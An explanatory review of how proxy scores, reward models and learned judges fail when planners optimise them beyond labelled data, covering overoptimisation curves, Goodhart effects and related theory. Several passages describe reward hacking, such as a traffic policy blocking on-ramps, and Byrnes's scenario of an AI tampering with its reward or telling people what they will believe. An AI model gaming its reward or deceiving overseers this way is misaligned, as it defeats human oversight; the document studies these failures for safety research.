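# Validating proxy-based planning when outcome labels and proxy use come from different distributions

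## The gap between where outcomes are labelled and where plans are scored

A planner is any procedure that generates candidate courses of action, scores them and picks one. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Tree search and the optimisers that control robot arms are more elaborate versions of the same idea. The score is seldom the outcome the designer cares about, such as a patient's survival or a parcel's delivery, because that outcome can be observed only after someone has carried out the plan. Planners therefore score candidates with a proxy, a learned or chosen quantity that stands in for the outcome and that a computer can calculate in advance.

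Designers check a proxy by comparing it with outcome labels, which record what they care about, such as whether a goal was reached, a patient survived or an answer was correct. The labels cover cases that somebody has already observed, but the planner applies the proxy to newly generated plans, many of which are unlike any of those cases. The problem of validating proxy-based planning is to determine whether the proxy's agreement with the labels on observed cases is good evidence of its accuracy on new plans.

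### One planner and its two distributions

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, a preprint on small simulated robot tasks, studied a planner simple enough to take apart. In one task a robot arm has to pull open a drawer. A policy that imitates ten scripted demonstrations already manages this, and the planner tries to improve on it. At every time step the planner

1. takes the next 20 actions that the imitating policy would perform and adds random noise to make 256 variants;
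2. runs each variant through the simulator to see where the arm would go;
3. adds up a learned score over the 20 predicted steps;
4. averages the variants, with more weight on those that score higher, performs the first action of that average, and starts again.

The proxy is the learned score from a small neural network, which Bakshi and Bose trained on pairs of short clips labelled by which clip went better. A noisy computer teacher supplied most of the labels, and Bakshi and Bose supplied some by eye. The clips came from the demonstrations and from runs of the imitating policy with varying amounts of noise. These clips make up the *label distribution*, the distribution of situations and actions that have outcome labels. The *planner's distribution* is the distribution of plans that the planner scores, and especially of those it selects.

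With 500 labels from the computer teacher, the network ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, which is decent by the usual standards of machine learning. But on the planner's own 256 variants, the learned score had almost no correlation with the true return (0.07).

*Overlap* is the degree to which cases common under the planner's distribution also occur under the label distribution. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the planner searches for a high score. In the drawer task, the temperature controls this pressure. At a high temperature all 256 variants count almost equally, and near zero the planner keeps only the best-scoring one, which is best-of-N. In other systems, the natural measure is the number of candidates or the distance from a starting policy. *Regret* is the true value lost by choosing with the proxy instead of taking the best available option.

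The drawer gives all of this some numbers. Under gentle search the arm earned an average true return of 707 and opened the drawer in 18 of 20 runs. Under hard search the return fell to 504, with 11 of 20 opened. The imitating policy, with no planning at all, earned 898. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the learned score with the true reward, hard search earned 1,090, so the learned proxy cost roughly 586 points. (That is only an estimate of regret, since even a planner with a perfect score may miss the best possible plan.)

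Regret depends on both overlap and the proxy's accuracy. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), a preprint on planning with world models (learned models that predict how a situation will change under given actions), bounds a planner's regret using an estimate of the model's error and a weight for how well the training data support the planner's choices. Planning with a somewhat inaccurate model can still be safe if the planner stays near the data, or even far from the data if the model happens to be accurate there.

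### Why planning widens the gap

A change of hospital or season can also make the cases a model is used on differ from the labelled ones. In planning, however, the direction of the shift depends on the proxy itself. A search for high scores selects both good plans and plans that the proxy overrates. It discards ordinary plans, which get ordinary scores because the proxy is roughly right about them. The more extensive the search, the more the winning plan's score tends to come from proxy error. Statistical theory can bound this effect.

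In one recorded drawer episode, the arm lifted its hand into a part of the workspace and kept it there because the network happened to score that region highly. The training data never covered the region, so the network had no examples from which to learn that it was bad.

A search can even discard a good plan it has already found. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026), another preprint on world models, describes a test that executes the planner's current plan after every round of search, so it records plans that worked even if the planner later drops them. Across two tasks, there were 82 problems in which the planner found a working plan but finished with a failing one, and in which the two could be compared. In all 82, the world model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan.

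An agent that learns only by acting can correct some of its overestimates. If it expects too much reward from an action, it tries the action, gets less than it expected, and lowers its estimate. But a planner can use predictions alone to put together a long sequence of actions that it has never tried, and it first tests the sequence by executing it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), also a preprint, similarly argues that learned models are uncertain where data are scarce and that no trial and error corrects the resulting mistakes. One common remedy is to keep collecting feedback on what the agent does and retrain the proxy as it goes. This works well for mistakes that do little harm the first time, but it can't prevent the damage from a plan that is harmful on its first execution.

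Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes the argument furthest in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, last revised in January 2026. He considers a future AI that thinks up plans and scores each with a value function, a learned estimate of the reward a plan will bring. Many value functions fit the same reward history but can disagree about cases outside it. If the AI thinks of a new invention, or of tampering with its own reward signal, the value function has to score a thought unlike any in that history. Byrnes expects it to do so by matching pieces of the new thought to older thoughts with recorded rewards. He argues that such a system is useful only because it comes up with new ideas, and that the value function is most prone to error when scoring them.

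This argument concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built, and the evidence from existing planners is mixed. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* applied its test to thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In six of them, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that the search had solved at some point. In a task where a simulated arm opens a window, Bakshi and Bose found that most states fell outside the labelled data even without search, and that harder search still improved the true return. When overlap is low, the proxy's quality is unknown, and sometimes the proxy is good enough.

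### A flaw in one plan out of a thousand

A proxy can pass a fair test and still lead a planner to choose bad plans most of the time. Suppose 0.1% of candidate plans have a flaw that makes them bad in reality, but the proxy scores them above all other plans.

An auditor who labels 1,000 randomly drawn candidates will find one flawed plan on average, and has a 37% chance of finding none. Even if one turns up, the auditor will probably report, correctly, that the proxy was right about 99.9% of the time.

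A planner that draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one picks a flawed plan whenever the batch contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This probability rises steeply with optimisation pressure, from 1% with 10 candidates to 9.5% with 100 and above 99.9% with 10,000. A test with few candidates is therefore weak evidence that a deployment with many will be safe. Labelling the plans that the planner picks would expose the flaw with far fewer labels, because ten picks from separate batches of 1,000 give the same chance of catching it as 10,000 random candidates.

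This all assumes that flawed plans score highest. If the flaw didn't affect the score, the planner would pick a flawed plan 0.1% of the time, the same as a random draw. Between these extremes, the rate depends on how much the flaw raises the score. If scores follow a bell curve and the flaw adds one standard deviation, a flawed plan will score highest in a batch of 1,000 a little under 2% of the time.

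*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a preprint on systems that generate several answers and check them with an imperfect verifier, gives a formula that helps show where the assumption enters. If the system submits a random accepted answer, its success rate is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, multiplied by the share of accepted answers that are correct. That share is an average, and ordinary labelled data can be used to estimate it. Many systems submit the top-scoring answer instead, so their success depends on the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. That share may be higher than the average, if the highest scores go mostly to correct answers, or much lower, as in the example, and only labels near the top can show which is true.

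*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, orders the uses of a verifier's score by whether anything searches for options that score highly. According to the survey, when engineers use a verifier to filter demonstrations recorded without access to it, its errors average out over the set. A planner acts on one plan at a time, the one with the highest score, so the errors don't average out.

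### Why the labels are missing

Designers could label the planner's plans, but how well that works depends on why the labels are missing.

Often there are no outcome labels where the planner goes, because the recorded data come from an earlier policy that never went there. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version of this problem called selective labels. For example, courts learn whether a defendant is re-arrested only if a judge released that defendant. New data can close this kind of gap. In the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose kept the total at 500 labels but used half of them on runs of the planner itself, and the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

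In other cases designers know which outcomes they need to label, but the labels are slow, expensive or dangerous to get. A five-year survival label, for example, takes five years. Time and money can at least partly solve the first two problems, but getting a dangerous label can mean causing the harm. Byrnes describes the normal way of fixing an AI agent as a loop in which people train it, watch what it does, and switch it off and adjust the reward if it misbehaves. This loop works only if people can survive and reverse the failures. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, a forum essay, calls the step from the training domain to a domain where an AI could take over a "distributional leap". More data about that second domain can come only from simulations or milder versions of the situation, and using it requires an argument that the results carry over to the real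 thing.

The hardest gap to fill is one where the label has no clear meaning. Suppose a designer defines a good plan as one that a human overseer approves, and the planner produces a plan that the overseer cannot understand. The overseer can still approve or reject it, but the label no longer measures what the designer wanted to know. Byrnes describes an AI trained to give people the right answer to questions they can already answer. On harder questions, it may keep giving right answers or start giving answers that people will believe are right. Approval labels cannot distinguish these two behaviours, however many the designer collects, so the designer needs a better judge or a better definition of the outcome.

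The drawer task showed a mild form of this problem. One author compared 300 pairs of clips by eye, marked 55 of them "can't tell", and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the rest. The network trained on these labels had the best held-out accuracy in the study, 0.97, but under hard search the planner using it never opened the drawer in 20 runs. When Bakshi and Bose trained on all 300 pairs in their true order, the drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the decided pairs, also in true order, it never opened. The planner needed the order of the pairs that a person could not judge. Such pairs were also more common among the planner's own candidates, where Bakshi and Bose called about 70% of pairs ties, compared with 13% to 18% of the recorded drawer pairs. The true order of these pairs was available from the simulator, so a better measuring instrument would have solved the problem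 here, but there may be no such instrument for a plan that no one understands.

### Wrong everywhere, or right only where someone checked

A proxy can fail in two ways, which require different evidence. First, it may measure the wrong thing even in the recorded cases, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome measurement error. They cite models that predict the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise costs while improving health, so the proxy is inaccurate even for ordinary patients. Second, a proxy may track the outcome well in the recorded cases but poorly elsewhere.

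*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a proxy on the latter failure. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that some base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. The correlation requirement excludes the trivial case of an agent that maximises the exact opposite of the true reward. That agent does badly, but nobody would say that it exploited a reasonable proxy.

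The paper's main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway on-ramps. Cars already on the motorway then moved freely while those on the ramps stood still, and the true reward fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380 (the median of five training runs). Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp, so no check of the proxy on normal traffic would have included the situation in which it failed.

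Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, that helps distinguish the two failures. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly in every case, including unseen cases, and consider which worries remain. The main worry remains if the label is the cost of care, but the worry about blocked ramps disappears if the label is actual commuting time, because a perfect prediction for that plan would include the long wait. Byrnes makes much the same distinction between outer alignment (whether the reward matches the designer's intention) and inner alignment (whether the learned value function matches the reward).

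Collecting more labels of the same kind in the situations the planner reaches can repair a proxy that extrapolates badly. But if the labels measure the wrong thing, collecting more of them won't fix that, and may make matters worse by making the planner better at pursuing the wrong outcome. A held-out test cannot reveal the error, because it compares the proxy with the same faulty labels. Guerdan and colleagues suggest checking a model against several other outcomes that experts also consider related to the real goal.

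The two failures can be hard to tell apart using the recorded data alone. Byrnes compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. If the data contain only lies that somebody caught, both rules fit every label, and the difference appears only once a planner finds a lie that nobody will notice.

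## Theory: what labels from one distribution can establish about another

More records of caught lies would not help a designer distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. A proxy's accuracy on new plans is often not identifiable from the labels alone, but statisticians can work out in theory which extra assumptions would make it identifiable.

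Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved the basic result for classifiers. They assume an analyst knows how often each input occurs with each label in the original setting, but only how often each input occurs in the new one. If there are no restrictions on the classifier, the analyst can work out its accuracy in the new setting if and only if the assumptions about how the two settings differ leave just one possible relation between inputs and labels there.

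Two assumptions are common. Under *covariate shift*, the frequencies of inputs change, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same, and every new input also occurs in the labelled data. Under *label shift*, the frequencies of labels change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but has the same symptoms. Garg and colleagues show that the same data can fit both assumptions, and that the two then give different answers.

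For example, suppose half of the labelled plans are good. The proxy gives a high score to 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, so its accuracy is 80%. In the new setting, 84% of plans get a high score. Under covariate shift, a high-scoring plan still has a 75% chance of being good, and the proxy's accuracy falls to 77%. Under label shift, the proxy still gives a high score to 90% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, so 90% of plans must now be good, and accuracy rises to 88%. The data are equally consistent with both figures, so methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled plans all depend on some assumption of this kind.

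Covariate shift assumes that the same plan in the same situation has the same chance of success whoever proposes it, which is often reasonable for a planner. This does not extend to different plans with the same score, because a plan that a search found for its high score may be worse than an ordinary plan with that score. Covariate shift also requires the planner's plans to occur in the labelled data, and this requirement fails.

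### Two regions, with labels in only one

Suppose a robot's workspace has a left half and a right half. All the labelled plans stay on the left, where the proxy is correct 95% of the time, and all the plans the planner picks go to the right. The proxy could be correct about every plan on the right or wrong about all of them, and the labels and picks would be the same in both cases. Any method of estimating the proxy's accuracy on the planner's picks from this data therefore gives the same estimate in both cases. Since the true accuracy is 100% in one case and 0% in the other, the estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in at least one of them, no matter how many plans on the left are labelled.

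Partial overlap narrows the range. If 70% of the picks stay on the left and the proxy is right about 95% of those, its overall accuracy is between 66.5% and 96.5%. The range is as wide as the share of picks that fall where there are no labels. Similar reasoning gives bounds on a new policy's value from logged decisions. To narrow the range further, the designer must assume something that connects the two halves, for example that outcomes change only gradually from one place to the next.

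### The Ben-David bound

Researchers in domain adaptation study models that learn from one distribution and then work on another. Their best-known results are upper bounds on the error in the new setting, named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David. Tian (2024) gives a simple version in a set of lecture slides. It applies to a model chosen to fit the labelled data as well as possible. With high probability, the model's error rate in the new setting is no more than the sum of four terms:

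- the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve in the new setting;
- a sampling cost, 2C√(V/n), where n is the number of labels, V measures how flexible the model type is, and C is a constant;
- twice the average difference between the two settings in the probability of a label given the input;
- twice the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

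More labels reduce only the sampling error. The third term is an average over the *labelled* inputs, so in the workspace example it can be zero even if every outcome on the right is the reverse of what the proxy predicts. The last term has to account for that possibility, and it equals 2 when the distributions don't overlap. Because an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the distance reaches one half.

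A search over only a few candidates can reach that distance. Suppose the labels come from exactly the distribution that the planner draws its candidates from, and the planner keeps the highest-scoring of N candidates. Without tied scores, the distance between the picks and the labelled plans is 0.25 for N = 2, 0.47 for N = 4 and 0.53 for N = 5. The bound is therefore empty once N reaches 5, even though the labelled data include every kind of plan the planner can pick.

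Refined versions replace total variation with a smaller distance that counts only the differences that models of the chosen type can detect. This helps when the shift has little effect on what the model computes, as with a change in image brightness that doesn't alter the output of any model of that type. It probably helps less with a planner, because searching for high scores directly changes the distribution of the model's outputs.

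An empty bound is not evidence that the proxy is bad. Bakshi and Bose could not have used such a bound to predict, for example, that searching harder would help in their window-opening task.

### Low test error and large regret

A planner's designer cares less about the average error than about the regret it leads to. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied how error relates to regret when a reward model learns from labelled pairs of situations and actions, and a policy then maximises the learned reward. They measure test error as the average gap between learned and true reward, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. For given ε and L, they call a data distribution *safe* if every reward model with test error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L.

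They show that if the data distribution gives every situation-action pair some probability, it is safe for a small enough ε, because as the average error shrinks towards zero, the error on even the rarest pair must shrink too.

The order of the quantifiers is important here. For every such distribution there is a small enough ε, but there is no single ε that works for every distribution. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives a condition that guarantees safety:

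ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns ÷ range of rewards) × (lowest probability of any pair) × L

Here γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, and a policy's return is its total discounted reward. The factors before the lowest probability multiply to at most 0.71. If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million and the designer wants regret below 0.1, the condition requires a test error below about 0.00000007. The paper shows that the condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof would not relax it much.

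In practice, designers fix ε first, by stopping training once the error is acceptable. Suppose some bad policy, with regret of at least L, visits only pairs that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can give those pairs the highest possible reward and be exactly right everywhere else. Its test error is still below ε, but the bad policy is optimal under it. Fluri and colleagues call this an *error-regret mismatch*. Their example is a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers, but whose training data included almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A high reward for such answers would barely raise the test error, and a policy that maximises the learned reward could end up producing them.

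Sometimes no data distribution is safe. If ε is 1% and 100 bad policies visit entirely different pairs, they can't all have more than 1% of the data, so at least one will be rare enough for the reward model to overrate it unnoticed. The paper argues that chatbots may be in this position because harmful answers come in so many styles.

These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits the data, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many failures in real systems are caused by such models.

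Designers often try to limit the damage with *regularisation*, which subtracts a penalty from the learned reward as the policy moves away from a trusted reference policy. Fluri and colleagues found that, with regularisation, a small enough test error guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference if the data cover every pair, the reference policy minimises the penalty, and there is room to improve on it under the true reward. But they also found that for any fixed penalty and any fixed positive error, some data distributions still allow a large regret. The bad behaviour has to be rarer in the data than it would without the penalty, because the reward model must overrate it by enough to outweigh the penalty, and a larger error keeps the average low only if it applies to fewer cases.

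This argument holds only if the reward model's scores can be arbitrarily high. If the designer caps the scores, a strong enough penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, but it also rules out good plans far from it.

### A nearly perfect fit and the worst possible pick

A proxy's accuracy does not determine the planner's regret, even when the planner makes a single choice from a list, with no policy or sequence of actions. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026), a preprint on using learned predictions in place of laboratory tests, proves this with examples small enough to check by hand.

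A proxy can have a high R² and still lead a planner to a bad choice. R² is a common measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The proxy gives every candidate its true value except for one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. R² is 0.995, but the planner picks the worthless candidate because it has the highest score. A bad fit can also be harmless. If two candidates are worth 0 and 1 and the proxy scores them 0 and 11, R² is −199 but the planner still picks the better one.

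Mean squared error has the same weakness. Suppose one candidate out of 100 is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Proxy A is off by 0.2 on every candidate, so the good one scores at least 0.8 and the others at most 0.2. Proxy B is right except that it gives one worthless candidate a score of 2. Both have a mean squared error of 0.04, but a planner using A picks the best candidate and a planner using B picks a worthless one.

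Both examples use deliberately placed errors, but Ma and Zhao also show that selection inflates ordinary random error. If the proxy's errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale σ, then the proxy overrates its pick from N candidates by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. In some cases the inflation grows in proportion to √(ln N), so no general bound can grow more slowly.

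In the simplest such case, all candidates have the same true value and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed. The planner then picks the candidate with the highest error. On average, the proxy overrates that candidate by about 1.54 standard deviations of the error when there are 10 candidates, and by 3.24 when there are 1,000. The same proxy's errors average zero on randomly drawn candidates.

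Here the planner loses nothing by its choice, because all the candidates are equally good, but the outcome is worse than the score predicted. Suppose instead that the true values also follow a normal distribution, independent of the errors and with the same spread. The pick from 1,000 candidates then scores 4.58 standard deviations above the mean on average, of which half, 2.29, is true value. The best candidate has an average true value of 3.24, so regret is about 0.95. With 10 candidates, regret is only 0.45, but the pick's average true value is also lower, at 1.09. Wider search therefore makes the chosen plan's score less reliable but still finds better plans. It makes outcomes worse only if the errors are larger in the tail or fall mainly on bad plans, like the flaw in one plan out of a thousand.

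In practice, accuracy misleads much more often on some tasks than on others. Ma and Zhao trained 432 proxies on three design tasks for which they knew every candidate's true value, and measured how closely R² tracked the regret of best-of-100 selection. The rank correlation was between 0.59 and 0.80 on two tasks that involved tuning small models. It was only between 0.33 and 0.38 on a benchmark of 15,625 neural network designs, and the two kinds of task could not be told apart from R² alone.

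### Getting the order right

The planner just compares scores, so only their order matters. Ma and Zhao show that regret is at most ε for every possible set of candidates if and only if the proxy always gives the better of two candidates the higher score when their true values differ by more than ε.

If the proxy meets the criterion, the planner's pick can't be more than ε worse than the best candidate, because the best candidate would then have the higher score and the planner would have picked it instead. Conversely, if the proxy ranks two candidates that differ by more than ε in the wrong order, a planner choosing between just those two will lose more than ε.

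The word "every" makes this criterion demanding. If a planner always has some good candidates, the proxy doesn't need to sort the bad ones correctly. It is enough that no clearly bad plan outscores the best plan in the set. An overall rank correlation does not measure this, because it gives the many comparisons among mediocre plans as much weight as the few at the top.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a preprint on finding good designs using only past evaluations, focus on the comparisons near the top. They define a ranking error as the probability that the proxy fails to score a randomly drawn near-optimal design above a randomly drawn worse one. Their upper bound on this error is the sum of

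- the ranking error on the training data;
- terms for the model's flexibility and the limited number of samples;
- a shift term, for the difference between the training pairs and the pairs that matter.

For a proxy trained to predict values, the corresponding bound multiplies the squared error by 8/g², where g is the smallest gap in true value between a near-optimal design and a worse one. A gap of 0.1 makes that factor 800. Lyu and colleagues conclude that training on rankings is better when g is small and the shift is moderate. But the comparison is a little uneven because the bound for predicted values has no shift term. That bound seems to require training data that already represent the near-optimal designs.

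Their ranking error is also an average, so a rare flaw that gets a top score, like the one in 0.1% of plans, barely raises it. A proxy with such a flaw would fail Ma and Zhao's criterion, which allows no exceptions among well-separated pairs. But a designer with labels for only a sample of the pairs can't confirm that the rest contain no exceptions.

Lyu and colleagues use a smoothness assumption to replace the shift term with distances between designs, including the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the training data. They interpret this as a basic limit on offline optimisation. But a large upper bound doesn't prove a large error, and their own experiment gives some reason for optimism. They trained proxies on the worst 60% of designs for a standard two-dimensional test function. Ranking errors grew with distance from the data for all three training methods, yet the proxy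 from their own method recovered all three of the function's peaks. Their method also had the best average rank on a benchmark of five design tasks. That benchmark uses the best true score among 128 proposed designs, which is an easier test than choosing a single design.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, reviews proofs that for some classes of problems, no practical number of samples is enough to find a good solution. This holds even though a model can learn to predict values accurately and an optimiser with full access to the function can find the best solution. In one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no algorithm that uses a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a solution whose value is much less than 0.5 above the minimum, whatever distribution the samples come from. The minimum's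 location depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, but nearly all of the function's values can be predicted without knowing the critical part of that grouping.

Qian and colleagues require the proxy to be accurate only at the points the optimiser queries along its path, which is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere. This is sufficient for several standard algorithms, including greedy search on certain selection problems and gradient descent on convex functions. However, those points may lie far from the labelled data, where old labels can't show whether the proxy is accurate.

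### Two goals that agree in training

So far the errors could take any form that fits the data. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a more structured case, in which the training data fit two different goals. In their example, a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese. They call "go to the corner" a proxy goal. An agent that pursues it does well in training, whether or not the agent contains a learned score.

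A maze is *non-distinguishing* if every optimal way to pursue the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some optimal way to pursue the proxy goal loses more than a fixed amount, C, of the true return. In a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, the share of distinguishing mazes rises from α in training to β in deployment. The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

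Their first theorem assumes that returns run from 0 to 1 and that training ends with some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy is perfect for the proxy goal in deployment but has a true return more than β × C below the best. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 1,000, always running to the corner lowers average return by at most 0.001. If ε is 0.001, training may never correct the habit. As with the error-regret mismatch, the theorem shows that a bad result is possible, but not how likely it is.

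The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. An adversary chooses the mazes that maximise the policy's expected regret, and training minimises that regret. A policy that can see which maze it is in could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore under any deployment distribution over the same mazes. A policy that always runs to the corner fails this test because the adversary can choose mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

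The guarantee requires that training can include the distinguishing cases and that the reward there is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions and note that other assumptions may be necessary if no distinguishing cases are available before deployment. In their grid-world experiments, training methods that search for high-regret mazes were more robust than training on randomly drawn mazes, but they still sometimes produced agents that pursued the proxy goal. A simulator can supply the missing mazes and a correct reward, but for the selective labels of courts or hospitals, nobody has recorded the outcomes the adversary would need.

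### Testing on held-out requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in the preprint *Alignment via Generalization*, propose using many proxies and holding some out of training for testing. Each proxy is a single testable requirement with three parts: a loss measure, a distribution of cases, and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement could be to drive much as people do in normal traffic, and another to avoid collisions in a collection of hazardous scenes. Hazards are rare on the road, but the designer can give the collision requirement as much weight as any other. Once the car meets the first requirement, imitating people more closely can't make up for failing the second.

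The mathematics assumes that the designer can draw new requirements independently from a distribution. To test a finished system, the designer draws new requirements, collects examples for each and accepts the system only if it passes them all. With 120 requirements and 35 examples for each (4,200 in all), a system that breaks more than 5% of requirements by a margin of over 0.1, on a loss scale from 0 to 1, has at most a 5% chance of passing. Lowering the limit on broken requirements from 5% to 1% takes 600 requirements and 21,000 examples.

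The drop in the system's performance from the training requirements to new ones is harder to estimate. The number of new requirements needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. This is true even if the system's score on each requirement is known exactly.

The test requires no assumptions about the system's internals. If the loss measures real outcomes and the tested system includes the planner with its full search, the test also covers the effect of selection. Passing is therefore better evidence than low error on held-out examples of one requirement, because a planner that exploits a gap in one requirement may well fail another. But the system must be final before the test. If designers use the results to choose between systems, they need new requirements or an analysis that accounts for the choice.

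The guarantee covers only the distribution the requirements come from. In the two-region workspace, if no requirement includes cases from the right half, a system can pass every test and fail on every plan it picks there. If some requirements do include the right half, somebody must be able to measure outcomes there, so labels for the missing region were available. Assuming a family of requirements is most useful between these two cases, when designers can think of many ways for a plan to fail and test each one, but can't write a single score that covers them all.

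A large family of requirements can still have gaps, because many of them may be near-copies of each other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and look for missing ones by studying failures. They warn that the agent and the system under test may share blind spots, in which case drawing more requirements from the same agent would not reveal them.

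## Experiments that optimise against a learned judge

Theory can show that a planner may exploit its proxy, but not how often it will. To measure that, an experimenter needs the true outcome of every plan the planner picks, including plans unlike any in the labelled data. It would cost too much to have people judge them all, so experimenters use a substitute for the truth. This may be an answer key, a simulator's record of what happened, or a large "gold" model whose scores count as true by definition. With a gold model, a typical experiment has four steps:

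1. The gold model labels a set of plans.
2. The experimenter trains a weaker model on those labels to serve as the proxy.
3. A planner searches for plans with high proxy scores, under increasing optimisation pressure.
4. At each level of pressure, the experimenter records the proxy score and the gold score of the chosen plans.

In many of these experiments, a language model generates the plans, which are answers to a prompt. The proxy is a *reward model*, trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a judge would prefer. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

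### The first overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept 10% of the pairs for testing. The answers came from the same language model that the planner started from, so any shift between the labelled answers and the chosen ones was due to optimisation alone.

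They tested best-of-N and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, K, which measures how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-N, K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0 for one candidate, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d = √K, these formulas fitted the rise in gold score:

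- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. At twice that distance the gain is zero, so the chosen answers are no better than random ones. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

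Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and they report that the predictions were accurate. Larger proxies and more labelled comparisons both led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out pairs withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their size. If that holds, ordinary validation can at least help a designer choose between proxies trained on the same kind of data.

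The curves are harder to use for setting a safe limit on optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so a limit found for one planner doesn't apply to the other. Penalising divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

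In the earlier example, true values and errors were independent and normally distributed, and wider search kept finding better plans. The gold score fell here, so the proxies' errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the answer.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a preprint, ask how far a planner can usefully move from its starting policy when its proxy has learned from M comparisons. In their theoretical model, each possible answer has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no planner can expect to gain more than

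σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines a limit from the divergence with a limit from the data. With a divergence of K, the planner can pick roughly the best of e^K answers. The expected maximum of n normal draws grows like σ√(2 ln n), so the gain is at most σ√(2K). M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The planner has no information about the rest, so it can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM.

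The useful amount of divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Searching further gains nothing and may do harm. Doubling the achievable gain requires raising the amount of data to about the fourth power, for example from 1,000 relevant answers to a trillion.

In this model, a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, whereas a real reward model generalises to new answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the formula on real models. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they found the highest gold score that each proxy reached at any N. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten amounts of data, compared with 80.3%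 for √M and 57.1% for M.

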